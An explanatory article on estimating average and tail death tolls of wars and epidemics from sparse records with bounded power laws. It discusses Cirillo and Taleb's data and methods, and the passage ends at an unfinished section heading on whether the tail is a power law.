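# Estimating the average and tail of rare catastrophes from sparse historical records with bounded power laws

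## Why a few disasters make the average hard to estimate

Wars, epidemics, earthquakes and large bank losses vary enormously in size, and a few of the largest events account for most of the harm on record. Governments, insurers and banks that prepare for these events often want to know the average number of deaths or amount of money lost per event. The obvious estimate is the sample mean, the average of the recorded events. It is unreliable for disasters, though it works well enough for car accidents. A disaster record's mean depends heavily on whether the record happens to include one of the rare, extremely large events.

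*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC, with an average toll of 4.9 million deaths and a median of only 76,000. By its central estimates, the Black Death alone accounts for 39 per cent of all the deaths in the list, and four outbreaks (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS) account for 82 per cent. Removing the Black Death lowers the average to 3.0 million, while adding a second outbreak of the same size to the full list raises it to 6.7 million. Actuaries call this the principle of a single big jump, which *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes as extreme values dominating the total.

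Ordinary quantities such as human height stay close to their average, while war deaths vary far more widely. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights kept their average of about 1.7 metres but varied as war deaths do. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would record long runs of tiny heights, then an enormous one that sharply raised the average.

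### Power-law tails and infinite means

The survival function of a quantity X is the chance that X exceeds a given level x, written P(X > x). X has a power-law tail if, above some threshold L, this chance falls in proportion to x to the power minus alpha. In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution,

P(X > x) = (L/x)^alpha for every x above L.

The tail exponent, alpha, determines how quickly the probability of exceeding a level falls as the level rises. For a level ten times as high, the probability is 100 times lower at alpha = 2, 10 times lower at alpha = 1, and only about 6.3 times lower at alpha = 0.8.

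Two other conventions are common, and mixing them up causes errors. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other very large observations, uses the shape parameter xi, equal to 1/alpha, so a larger xi means a heavier tail. Other authors report alpha plus 1, the exponent of the density (the curve whose area gives probabilities). Clauset's estimate of 1.53 for interstate wars is a density exponent and corresponds to an alpha of 0.53.

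Whether X has a finite mean depends on alpha. For a quantity that never falls below L, the mean equals L plus the area under the survival function to the right of L. For a Pareto distribution, the area between L and some high level K is

L^alpha × (K^(1 − alpha) − L^(1 − alpha)) / (1 − alpha).

If alpha is above 1, K^(1 − alpha) approaches zero as K grows, and the mean approaches alpha × L / (alpha − 1). With L = 100, this limit is 200 for an alpha of 2, 1,100 for an alpha of 1.1 and 10,100 for an alpha of 1.01. If alpha is below 1, K^(1 − alpha) grows without limit, and so does the area. If alpha is exactly 1, the area is L × ln(K/L), which also grows without limit, though slowly. The mean is therefore infinite whenever alpha is 1 or below.

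The same rule extends to other moments. The moment of order p is the average of X to the power p, so the mean is the moment of order 1, and the variance depends on the moment of order 2. The moment of order p is finite only if alpha exceeds p (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*). A tail with an alpha of 1.5 therefore has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the usual margins of error around its sample mean do not apply.

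When a distribution has an infinite mean, every draw and every sample average is still finite, but the law of large numbers fails, so the average of a growing sample does not settle on a fixed value. Miao and colleagues review a related result for independent Pareto losses with alpha at or below 1. If several people pool such losses and split the total equally, each person's share is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given level, and adding more people to the pool does not lower that probability. A sample mean is an equal share of this kind, so lengthening the record tends to raise the mean instead of making it a more precise estimate.

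### A sample of 1,000 that misses the mean

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, give an example with a known answer. Their losses follow a power law with an alpha of 0.8 between L = 100 and an upper bound H of 100 million. They remove everything beyond H and spread its probability over the rest, which is hard truncation. Write Y for this bounded quantity. Its mean is finite:

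mean of Y = alpha / (1 − alpha) × L^alpha × (H^(1 − alpha) − L^(1 − alpha)) / (1 − (L/H)^alpha).

The distribution's true mean is 4 × 39.81 × (39.81 − 2.51), or about 5,940, after a final division that changes the result by less than 0.002 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses from the distribution, and the sample mean was 3,516, about 60 per cent of the true mean. They repeated this to get 1,000 samples. The sample means varied widely, but their average was 5,882, close to the true mean.

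A calculation from the same parameters shows where the true mean comes from.

| Size of loss | Expected number in 1,000 draws | Share of the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 842 | 4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 133 | 6% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 21 | 10% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 3.4 | 16% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.08 | 39% |

Each tenfold step up in size contributes about 1.6 times as much to the mean as the step below it, because the losses grow tenfold while their number falls by less than that. Losses above 1 million account for 64 per cent of the mean, yet 54 per cent of samples of 1,000 contain none of them. Those samples average about 2,100, which is too low. A sample that includes a very large loss overestimates the mean by a much wider margin. One loss of 50 million adds 50,000 to the average of 1,000 draws, which puts the estimate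 at more than eight times the true mean. The sample mean is thus usually too low and occasionally far too high. These errors cancel only over a great many samples, and for wars and epidemics we have only one.

More data would reduce the error, but the amount needed is impossible to collect. The standard deviation of Y in this example is about 325,000, so the mean of 1,000 draws has a standard error of roughly 10,300, which is larger than the true mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true mean would take about 300,000 draws.

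The average can also be hard to estimate when alpha is above 1. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, considers the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. Its alpha is about 1.13, so its mean is finite, but 92 per cent of observations fall below that mean. In the truncated example the proportion is 96 per cent.

### Why a finite maximum is not enough

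The losses from any real disaster have an upper limit. A bank worth $10 billion cannot lose $15 billion, and a war cannot kill more people than are alive. A quantity with a finite upper bound has a finite mean, however heavy its tail looks below the bound. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) observe in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* that if war deaths had an infinite mean, war would eventually annihilate humanity.

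Even a finite mean can be hard to estimate. Taleb and Cirillo explain the difficulty by noting that the largest observation, M, lies far below the upper bound, H. A bounded tail and an unbounded power law look the same up to M and differ noticeably only near H, where there are no data. In the war record, for example, no conflict in 2,000 years has killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population, the share that Cirillo and Taleb give for the Three Kingdoms wars in China.

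In the truncated example, half of all samples of 1,000 have a largest loss below about 865,000, which is less than 1 per cent of H. Losses above that level make up 65 per cent of the true mean. Taleb calls the part of the mean that lies above the largest observation "hidden". The cut-off doesn't show in the sample either. When Cirillo and Taleb fitted an unbounded Pareto distribution to their 1,000 draws, they got an alpha of 0.81, which implies an infinite mean.

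The mean still depends heavily on the cut-off, H. Raising H from 100 million to 1 billion increases the true mean from 5,940 to about 9,650, although only one draw in 75,000 would land in the added range. No realistic sample would be enough to distinguish the two cases, so H has to come from outside the record of events, for instance from a census or a balance sheet.

The sample's useful information about the tail is in how quickly events become rarer with size, not in the average. Of 1,000 draws, about 158 exceed 1,000 and about 25 exceed 10,000, and this rate of decline is enough to estimate alpha with moderate error (a standard error of 0.08 in Cirillo and Taleb's sample). Taleb therefore recommends estimating alpha first and computing the mean from it, a "plug-in" estimate, instead of averaging the observations. This estimate depends on the slope among recorded events continuing to sizes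 that nobody has recorded, which account for most of the mean in the example. Real tails may not follow that slope, and this is the main way the approach can fail.

### Where the approach comes from

The statistical study of war sizes goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson. His data covered 315 conflicts between 1820 and 1949 with more than 300 deaths each, according to *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018). Richardson held that war sizes follow a power law and that new wars break out at random, with the same chance every year. Clauset tested both claims with modern methods on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 and could reject neither. Clauset's power law describes the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and its alpha of 0.53 would imply an infinite mean if the tail had no bound.

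To decide how high to build dykes, engineers in the Netherlands needed the distribution of the highest sea levels. Extreme value theory provides methods for estimating such distributions. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands showed that for most common distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst can therefore model the tail without modelling the smaller events.

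Bank regulation then made infinite means a practical problem. In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, gathered data from 89 banks on more than 47,000 losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed systems and similar causes. Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, fitted tails to eight lines of business and found xi above 1, hence an infinite mean, in six of them. Two years later Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examined what such models imply for risk management, including the possibility that a single loss ruins the bank. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list comparable estimates for other risks, with tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, around 0.7 for some windstorm losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes.

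Starting in 2015, Cirillo and Taleb combined these tools with the finite bound. They use a log transformation to turn the bounded quantity Y into an unbounded one, Z, fit the tail of Z, and use that fit to estimate the mean of Y. They call this the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data. They applied the method first to wars, then to bank losses, and in 2020 to epidemics.

Specialists disagree about whether a bound is the right remedy. Chen and Wang accept that the total amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models, arguing that these often fit the data better, and they warn that adding bounds may give "varying or even misleading results". Their warning is reasonable, because the mean in the truncated example depends heavily on a bound that cannot be found from a sample. But a government or a bank still needs a finite figure when it has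 to weigh one risk against another.

An analyst using the bounded approach first decides which events in the record to count and what toll to assign to each. The analyst then fits a power law to the largest events, adds the upper bound and computes the mean. The next step is to test how much the mean changes with the bound, the shape of the tail and errors in the historical figures. The mean is the average toll per event, so calculating a yearly risk also requires the frequency of events. Finally, the analyst decides which figures to report and with how much confidence.

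## Building the record from uncertain death tolls

The war record that Cirillo and Taleb compiled covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths among soldiers and civilians. It begins with Boudicca's revolt against Roman rule in Britain and ends with the war against Islamic State. Where historians disagree, the record has low, middle and high estimates. For the Second World War, the largest entry, these are 48, 73 and 85 million. The average toll is about 1.07 million and the median is 40,000 (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016, *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*).

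Few of these tolls come from original research. The main sources include the *Encyclopedia of Wars* by Charles Phillips and Alan Axelrod, and the books and website (Necrometrics) of Matthew White, a librarian who collects historical death tolls. Cirillo and Taleb checked the website's figures against the works it cites, but White himself had doubts about those works. In a passage reprinted in *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology*, a critical essay on his work, White admits to being "sometimes embarrassed" by where he had to look for statistics. He suspects that some writers use "over a million" to mean "a lot". Cirillo and Taleb also list *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) by the psychologist Steven Pinker, but Pinker took many of his war tolls from White, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a toll is accurate.

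The list of 72 epidemics is less well sourced. It includes only epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, which excludes SARS and MERS. The source numbers in Cirillo and Taleb's table are one behind those in their reference list. Once this is corrected, most rows, including the Black Death, come from Wikipedia's list of epidemics. The HIV/AIDS toll comes from Visual Capitalist, a website that publishes infographics. Only one row, for the 1656 plague in Naples, cites a journal article.

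The middle estimate for each epidemic is the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures. The Black Death's 137.5 million is halfway between 75 million and 200 million. When the range is wide, the midpoint depends mostly on the high figure. The Spanish flu's range is 17 to 100 million, so its midpoint is 58.5 million, while its geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product) is 41 million. Using geometric means for only the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu would lower the average death toll across all 72 outbreaks from 4.9 million to about 4.3 million.

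### What counts as one event

The average toll per war depends on where one war ends and the next begins. Historians group many campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453), and Cirillo and Taleb argue that some of these "named" conflicts may never have existed as single events. Pinker treats the Mongol invasions as one event lasting more than 125 years, while others divide the same fighting into 12 to 55 conflicts.

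Suppose the invasions killed 40 million people. An analyst could record them as one war with 40 million deaths, as 12 wars averaging 3.3 million, or as 55 wars averaging 730,000. The choice doesn't affect total deaths or the average per year, but it changes the average per war and the sizes of the largest wars, which the analyst uses to fit the tail.

Historians more often group ancient and medieval wars under broad names, which makes the distant past look deadlier per war. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a historian who grouped European wars as freely could treat everything from the Franco-Prussian War to the Second World War as one conflict. They therefore divide longer events into units of at most 25 years, about one generation. In the original war paper, they concede that this length is arbitrary.

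Dividing wars also creates a problem, because the standard method of fitting a tail treats events as independent, and successive parts of one long war are not. Cirillo and Taleb accept this reasoning for the Second World War, which they count as one event because the Battle of France and the attack on Pearl Harbor were connected.

The war record also does not follow the 25-year rule consistently. Its published excerpt lists the Three Kingdoms wars in China as one entry from 220 to 280, with 38 million deaths. The rule would split this into three entries averaging 12.7 million deaths.

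The epidemic list has no rule of this kind. The third plague pandemic is one entry, covering 1855 to 1960 and 18.5 million deaths, while cholera has six entries between 1816 and 1923. The seventeenth-century plagues of Seville, Naples, London and Vienna each have their own entry, although all four belong to the series of outbreaks that began with the Black Death. Grouping that series as broadly as the third pandemic would make the largest entry larger and remove many of the small ones.

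### Which deaths belong to a war

Hunger and disease can kill more people in wartime than weapons do, but historians don't always count these deaths. The toll for the Roman siege of Jerusalem includes people who starved, while the tolls for some other wars include only direct military deaths. Cirillo and Taleb do not correct for this inconsistency because they see no reliable way to separate the causes.

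They also include killings of citizens under Stalin and Mao, to match earlier studies. These killings don't meet their cited definition of armed conflict, which requires fighting between two parties, at least one of them a government. Clauset's record of interstate wars counts only battle deaths. Because the two records count different kinds of deaths, their tail exponents could differ even if both fits were perfect.

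A death from disease can also be counted in both a war and an epidemic. The epidemic list includes the plague outbreak during the Great Northern War of 1700–1721, with 192,000 deaths. If the war's toll includes deaths from disease, the same people appear in both records, and adding the two risks counts them twice.

### Events missing from the record

Of the 565 recorded wars, 504 took place after 1500, or about one a year, compared with one every 25 years in the fifteen centuries before. Cirillo and Taleb attribute the difference mainly to missing reports. They have no sources for wars in the Americas or Australia before Europeans arrived, and they expect gaps in the record for ancient Europe and sixteenth-century China.

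They argue that these gaps have little effect on the tail. Historians are unlikely to have missed a war that killed one or two million people, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa, so the missing wars are probably not among the largest 10 or 20 per cent. This is plausible for tolls as recorded, but less so for tolls scaled to today's population. On that scale, a war that killed 28,000 people in AD 60 counts as just over a million deaths, and a war that small could easily be missing from the historical record.

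The minimum of 3,000 deaths creates another gap because it applies before the tolls are rescaled. A war with 2,000 deaths in AD 60 would have a rescaled toll of about 74,000, but the record excludes it. For the first century, the rescaled record can be complete only above about 110,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb mainly use a threshold of 145,000, which avoids this problem, but they also report results for thresholds of 50,000 and 100,000, which are too low to avoid it.

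The epidemic list covers regions unevenly. Malta has three rows, the smallest with 3,000 deaths. Apart from HIV/AIDS, no row before 2008 describes an outbreak specific to sub-Saharan Africa. Leaving out small outbreaks makes the average toll too high, and leaving out very large ones makes it too low. The size and direction of the overall error are unknown.

### Rescaling to today's population

A rescaled toll expresses a past disaster as the same share of today's population. If X is the recorded toll, the rescaled toll is

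Y = X × (world population today / world population at the time).

Cirillo and Taleb use 7.2 billion for today's population in the war record and about 7.6 billion in the epidemic list. The rescaled war tolls below are calculated from the published tolls and populations, and the epidemic tolls are as published.

| Event | Middle estimate | World population then | Share killed | Rescaled toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
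| Three Kingdoms wars | 38 million | 202 million | 18.8% | 1,352 million |
| An Lushan rebellion | 13 million | 240 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
| First World War | 15.4 million | 1,777 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2,307 million | 3.2% | 228 million |
| Antonine plague | 7.5 million | 202 million | 3.7% | 283 million |
| Plague of Justinian | 62.5 million | 213 million | 29% | 2,247 million |
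| Black Death | 137.5 million | 392 million | 35% | 2,678 million |
| Spanish flu | 58.5 million | 2,307 million | 2.5% | 194 million |

Rescaling changes the ranking of events as well as their size. The Second World War has almost twice the recorded toll of the Three Kingdoms wars but only a sixth of their rescaled toll. The Antonine plague, which struck the Roman Empire from 165 to 180, ranks above the Spanish flu after rescaling. The average toll of the 72 epidemics rises from 4.9 million to about 85 million. The Black Death and the Plague of Justinian together account for 81 per cent of the rescaled deaths, compared with 57 per cent of the recorded ones.

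The main argument for rescaling is that it measures the danger to a person alive at the time. The Antonine plague killed about one person in 27, a far greater risk than 7.5 million deaths would represent today. Rescaling also suits a method built on an upper bound, because dividing by population gives every event the same limit. Without rescaling, the most people a war could in principle have killed rises from about 202 million in the third century to 7.2 billion in 2015.

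One objection to scaling death tolls by population is moral. The psychologist Robert Epstein, whom Cirillo and Taleb quote with approval, asked why anyone should be content with a decline in violence that is only relative to population. By that standard, two million war deaths in 2050 would be acceptable because the world would have nine billion people.

Rescaling can also mislead because it assumes that disasters grow in proportion to the world's population. The Three Kingdoms wars took place in China, yet their rescaled toll of 1.35 billion is close to China's entire population today. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a Roman war could not have reached the Americas, whereas a modern war could spread across the world. Saloni Dattani, in an essay on the Black Death, notes that medieval Europeans lacked the antibiotics that now treat bubonic plague. The figure of 2.7 billion therefore measures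 how severe the Black Death was, but is a poor forecast of what the same disease would do now.

Errors in past population figures carry over directly into the rescaled tolls. For the Plague of Athens in 429 BC, the epidemic list uses a world population of 50 million, although China alone probably had more than 40 million people. A world total of 160 million, which is closer to modern estimates, would reduce the rescaled toll from 13.4 million to about 4.2 million. For the Spanish flu, the list uses 2,307 million, which is the war record's figure for the Second World War. Using the war record's figure for the First World War, 1,777 million, would raise the flu's rescaled toll from 194 million to 252 million.

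Cirillo and Taleb's main estimates use rescaled tolls for wars but recorded tolls for epidemics, so the published averages for wars and epidemics are not directly comparable. The Black Death's recorded toll is 1.8 per cent of the upper bound in the epidemic analysis, even though it killed 35 per cent of the people then alive. Cirillo and Taleb say that their conclusions about epidemics hold with either kind of toll.

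Forecasting from recorded tolls means assuming that disasters do not grow with population, while forecasting from rescaled tolls means assuming that they grow in proportion to it. Both assumptions are extreme, but an analyst with no better model of how disasters spread can calculate the average both ways.

### The An Lushan rebellion

The general An Lushan rebelled against China's Tang dynasty in 755, and the war lasted until 763. The record has estimates of 8, 13 and 36 million deaths. The highest is the difference between two tax censuses, which registered about 53 million people shortly before the rebellion and about 17 million in 764.

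Pinker used a toll of 36 million and ranked the rebellion as the worst conflict in history relative to population. The South China Morning Post's *To history, today's violence is a speck* gives his toll as 429 million when rescaled to the mid-twentieth-century population. Cirillo and Taleb cite about 430 million as though it referred to today's population. With the population figures in their war record, 36 million deaths would rescale to 1.08 billion.

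The censuses counted taxpayers' households, so a household could disappear from the register without anyone in it dying. Families fled the fighting, and the court lost control of some provinces. Cirillo and Taleb, citing the historian C. P. Fitzgerald among others, attribute the inflated figure to the scattering of revenue officials. The China Project's *The end of China's golden age* (2021) also warns that the 36 million figure relies on disputed census records.

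The middle estimate of 13 million is also uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb write that no reliable method supports it and that the true toll could be ten times smaller. A toll of 1.3 million would be far below their low estimate of 8 million, so the recorded range excludes a value they consider possible.

The choice noticeably affects the sample mean. About 330 wars have rescaled tolls above 145,000, and their average toll is 17.7 million. Entering the rebellion at 36 million instead of 13 million would raise that average to about 19.8 million.

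### The Three Kingdoms

The Three Kingdoms wars followed the collapse of the Han dynasty. The evidence for their death toll is at least as weak as the evidence for An Lushan, although the estimates of 36, 38 and 40.3 million look much more certain. A Han census in 157 registered 56,486,856 people, and a census in 280, after the Jin dynasty had reunified China, registered 16,163,863. The difference of 40.32 million matches the high estimate in the war record.

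The two censuses were 123 years apart, so almost everyone registered in the first would have died by the second. The difference reflects births, epidemics, famines and migration as well as killing, and also the state's declining ability to register people. The kingdom of Wu, for example, had about 2.5 million registered inhabitants in 280, but the historian Harold Tanner puts its population at about a sixth of the Han total, or roughly 9 million.

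In *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, Gaddy and Gargiulo (2025) test this kind of subtraction more generally. Researchers using this method take population totals from before and after a crisis, project both to the time of the crisis with assumed growth rates, and treat the gap between them as the death toll. Using simulations and comparisons with better-validated methods, Gaddy and Gargiulo found that existing estimates of this type are often wrong by large and unpredictable margins.

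Suppose a crisis kills 5 million of 50 million people, and the next census misses a tenth of the 45 million survivors. Subtracting the census count of 40.5 million from the original population gives a toll of 9.5 million, almost double the true one. The assumed growth rate matters more when the censuses are far apart. Over the 123 years between the Han and Jin censuses, raising it from zero to 0.1 per cent a year would add about 7 million people to the projected population, and therefore to the toll.

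Gaddy and Gargiulo conclude that where the data are poor, the method's results are too sensitive to its assumptions to be informative. They trace prominent estimates for the Black Death and the 1918 influenza to the same method, so the problem also affects two of the four largest entries in the epidemic list.

The narrow range for the Three Kingdoms thus makes its death toll look more certain than it is, and drawing tolls at random from that range would hardly change the entry. Yet this entry accounts for more than a fifth of all rescaled deaths in events above the 145,000 threshold. Removing it would lower the average toll of those events from 17.7 million to about 13.7 million.

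### Recent wars and COVID-19

Modern death tolls are still disputed despite better records. Cirillo and Taleb note that the French army and the Algerian rebels gave different figures for Algeria's war of independence, and that there was no scientific count. Estimates for the genocide of Armenians and Syriacs in 1915–1917 have moved further apart over the past century.

Researchers can count reported deaths, interview a sample of households, or estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the crisis. Counts of reported deaths tend to miss deaths where hospitals and government offices have stopped working, and household surveys in those places can give very different results. A 2023 survey of the Central African Republic by Gang, O'Keeffe and colleagues, cited by Gaddy and Gargiulo, found mortality four times as high as in United Nations statistics.

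The official death tolls from the war in Gaza are also uncertain, as are the ages and sexes of the dead. According to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025), damaged infrastructure, disrupted security and political motives likely affected the tolls for 2023 and 2024. The study uses a Bayesian model to produce a range of plausible values instead of a single count.

An unfinished event is another problem because its toll can only rise. Cirillo and Taleb completed their epidemic paper in April 2020 and entered COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the midpoint between 117,000 and 150,000. In May 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (range 13.3 to 16.6 million). This is more than 110 times the original entry, partly because it includes deaths that were not reported as COVID-19 or that the pandemic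 caused indirectly.

Updating the COVID-19 row from 133,500 to 14.9 million deaths raises the average of the 72 epidemics only from 4.9 million to 5.1 million. But it makes COVID-19 the sixth-largest outbreak on Cirillo and Taleb's list, whereas the earlier figure was below the 200,000-death threshold they used to fit the tail.

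## Fitting a power law to the largest events

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies fitting a tail to only the events above a threshold, L. As L rises, the distribution of the excesses, the amounts by which events exceed L, tends towards a generalized Pareto distribution, much as the distribution of averages tends towards a normal distribution under the central limit theorem. Fitting only the tail suits wars and epidemics because historians know the small events least well and no theory predicts the shape of the whole distribution.

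### The generalized Pareto distribution

If an event X exceeds L, the chance that its excess is larger than w is approximately

P(X − L > w) = (1 + xi × w / sigma)^(−1/xi).

The scale, sigma, has the same unit as the data (here, deaths) and sets the typical size of an excess. If the shape parameter, xi, is positive, the 1 inside the brackets hardly matters when w is large, and the chance falls in proportion to w^(−1/xi), which is a power-law tail with alpha = 1/xi. If xi is zero, the formula becomes exp(−w/sigma), an exponential tail, which thins much faster. If xi is negative, the distribution stops at an excess of −sigma/xi.

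Cirillo and Taleb's main fit for wars has an xi of 1.5915 and a sigma of 496,668 above a threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths. The median excess over the threshold is then sigma/xi × (2^xi − 1), or about 628,000, so the median war above the threshold kills about 773,000 people. One in ten of these wars exceeds 12 million deaths, and one in a hundred exceeds about 475 million.

The simple Pareto distribution is the special case in which sigma equals xi × L. In the war fit, xi × L is about 231,000, less than half the fitted sigma, so just above the threshold the fitted curve falls more slowly than a simple Pareto with the same alpha. The two fall at the same rate only for events far above the threshold.

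Raising the threshold does not change xi, but it does change sigma. To see why, take two thresholds, L1 and L2, with L2 the higher. The chance of exceeding L2 by w, given that an event exceeds L2, is one value of the formula divided by another:

((1 + xi × (L2 − L1 + w) / sigma1) / (1 + xi × (L2 − L1) / sigma1))^(−1/xi).

This simplifies to the original formula with a new scale,

sigma2 = sigma1 + xi × (L2 − L1).

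Moving the war threshold from 145,000 to 500,000 raises sigma from 496,668 to about 1.06 million. Keeping the old sigma with the new threshold would understate the median excess by more than half.

### Choosing the threshold

The theorem describes what happens as L rises, but not how high L has to be. If L is too low, the sample includes events that do not follow the tail's pattern, which biases the estimate of xi, and if L is too high, too few events remain for a precise estimate. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 methods of choosing L and find none entirely satisfactory. In most data the tail pattern appears gradually, so no single threshold is correct. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20 events.

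Analysts usually begin with plots. If they plot the proportion of events above each size with both axes logarithmic (a log-log plot), a Pareto tail is a straight line with a slope of −alpha, so they look for the size at which the line straightens. However, a straight line is weak evidence of a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot.

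The mean excess plot shows, for each threshold, the average amount by which larger events exceed it. For an exponential tail, this average is constant. For a generalized Pareto tail with xi between 0 and 1, it rises in a straight line with a slope of xi / (1 − xi). Cirillo and Taleb's plots rise for both wars and epidemics, but their estimates of xi are above 1, where the unbounded tail has an infinite mean excess. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objects that the plot then estimates a quantity that does not exist. The upper bound makes the true mean excess finite, but the straight-line rule no longer follows from the theory. The rising plots are good evidence that the tail is heavier than exponential, but a lognormal tail would also produce them.

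Two other plots show estimates of xi itself. The Hill estimate is the average of ln(x/L) over all events above L. A Hill plot shows this estimate for different numbers of events, and the analyst looks for a stretch where the curve is level. Belzile and Davison call this "notoriously difficult", because the curve tends to wander. The Hill estimate also assumes a simple Pareto tail, which can change the result a lot. For the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, the Hill estimate is 2.53, while a generalized Pareto fit to the same tolls gives 1.62.

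The Pickands estimate compares gaps between ranked events. If X(k) is the k-th largest event, it is

xi = ln((X(k) − X(2k)) / (X(2k) − X(4k))) / ln 2.

The Pickands estimator uses only three events at a time, so its estimates vary a lot when the record is short. For the epidemic list, it gives 2.1, 3.6 and 2.2 when k is 4, 5 and 6. The war record is much longer, and Cirillo and Taleb read a value of about 1.5 from their Pickands plot.

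A goodness-of-fit test can supplement the plots by measuring the gap between the data and the fitted curve. The p-value is the proportion of samples drawn from the curve that would show a larger gap, and a very small p-value counts against the fit. For the war tail, Cirillo and Taleb report a p-value of 0.37, so the test gives no reason to reject the generalized Pareto distribution.

Newer methods choose the threshold automatically. Murphy, Tawn and Varty proposed one in 2025 that resamples the events above each candidate threshold, refits the tail each time, and picks the threshold with the smallest average gap between fitted and observed sizes. But automation has not produced agreement. Belzile and Davison applied 14 methods of fitting the generalized Pareto distribution, or an extension of it, to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The chosen thresholds left between 34 and 663 observations,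 and the estimates of xi ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

Perhaps the most useful check for a short record is to refit the tail at several thresholds and see whether xi stays the same, as the theory requires. In the published epidemic tolls, a threshold of 90,000 leaves 35 epidemics and gives an xi of about 2.4. At 200,000 xi is 1.62, and at 500,000, with 21 epidemics left, it is about 1.7. The estimate appears to settle from 200,000 upwards, which supports Cirillo and Taleb's choice of that threshold, but only mildly, because each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.5.

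### The fitted tails

Cirillo and Taleb estimate xi and sigma by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded excesses most probable. For recorded war tolls, they use a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which 331 of the 565 conflicts exceed. The last two rows of the table use tolls after the log transformation.

| Data | Threshold | Events | xi (standard error) | sigma (standard error) | alpha |
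|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, recorded tolls | 25,000 | 331 | 1.4985 (0.1233) | 90,620 (2,016) | 0.67 |
| Wars, rescaled tolls | 145,000 | about 330 | 1.5868 (0.1265) | 497,436 (2,097) | 0.63 |
| Wars, rescaled and transformed | 145,000 | about 330 | 1.5915 (0.1268) | 496,668 (1,483) | 0.63 |
| Epidemics, transformed | 200,000 | 25 | 1.62 (0.52) | 1,174,700 (536,500) | 0.62 |

The transformation barely affects the fit, because even the largest wars on record are well below the bound. Every xi in the table is above 1, so each of these tails would have an infinite mean without an upper bound. The choice of period makes little difference for wars. When Cirillo and Taleb used only conflicts since 1500, xi was 1.41 for recorded tolls and 1.47 for rescaled ones.

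Applying maximum likelihood to the 25 tolls in the published list reproduces the epidemic fit, with the same xi and almost exactly the same sigma. The fit also describes the middle of the tail well, with a median of 1.7 million deaths compared with 1.5 million for the 25 tolls.

### How precise the estimates are

For large samples, theory gives approximate standard errors for both parameters. With n events above the threshold, they are

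(1 + xi) / √n for xi, and sigma × √(2 × (1 + xi) / n) for sigma.

For epidemics, these formulas give errors of 0.52 in xi and about 538,000 in sigma, in line with the published errors. For the recorded war tolls, the error in xi is 0.137, slightly more than the published 0.1233, but the error in sigma is about 11,000, more than five times the published 2,016. For the transformed war tolls, the error in sigma is about 62,000, against a published 1,483. An error as small as 1,483 would mean that sigma had been estimated to within 0.3 per cent from some 330 wars, which is implausible. Numerical error in the fitting software is one possible cause. The estimates of sigma may still be right, but the larger errors are the better ones to use when carrying their uncertainty into an average.

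Even with those larger errors, xi for wars is about four standard errors above 1. Cirillo and Taleb also drew 100,000 samples with replacement from their war record and refitted the tail to each. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the samples gave an xi of 1 or less. The evidence that xi exceeds 1 for wars is therefore strong, if the generalized Pareto distribution is the right model.

The evidence for an infinite mean is much weaker for epidemics. The usual 95 per cent range for xi is about 0.6 to 2.6 (1.7 down to 0.4 for alpha), which includes tails with a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data from the upper tail could make the mean finite. They prefer to treat it as infinite, partly because the Hill plot stays above 1 and partly because of the maximum-to-sum ratio, which is the largest toll so far divided by the sum of all tolls so far. If the mean is finite, this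 ratio should shrink towards zero as the record grows, but it does not do so in the epidemic list.

Both sets of errors rely on large-sample theory, but the epidemic data contain only 25 events. Belzile and Davison warn that maximum likelihood estimates of xi and sigma can be badly biased in small samples. In their simulations of estimating a very high quantile, maximum likelihood did worse once xi reached 0.5, which they describe as rare in applications. The war and epidemic estimates of xi are about three times that. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations for a reliable exponent, even for the simple Pareto distribution, which has one fewer parameter to estimate.

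### Is the tail a power law at all?

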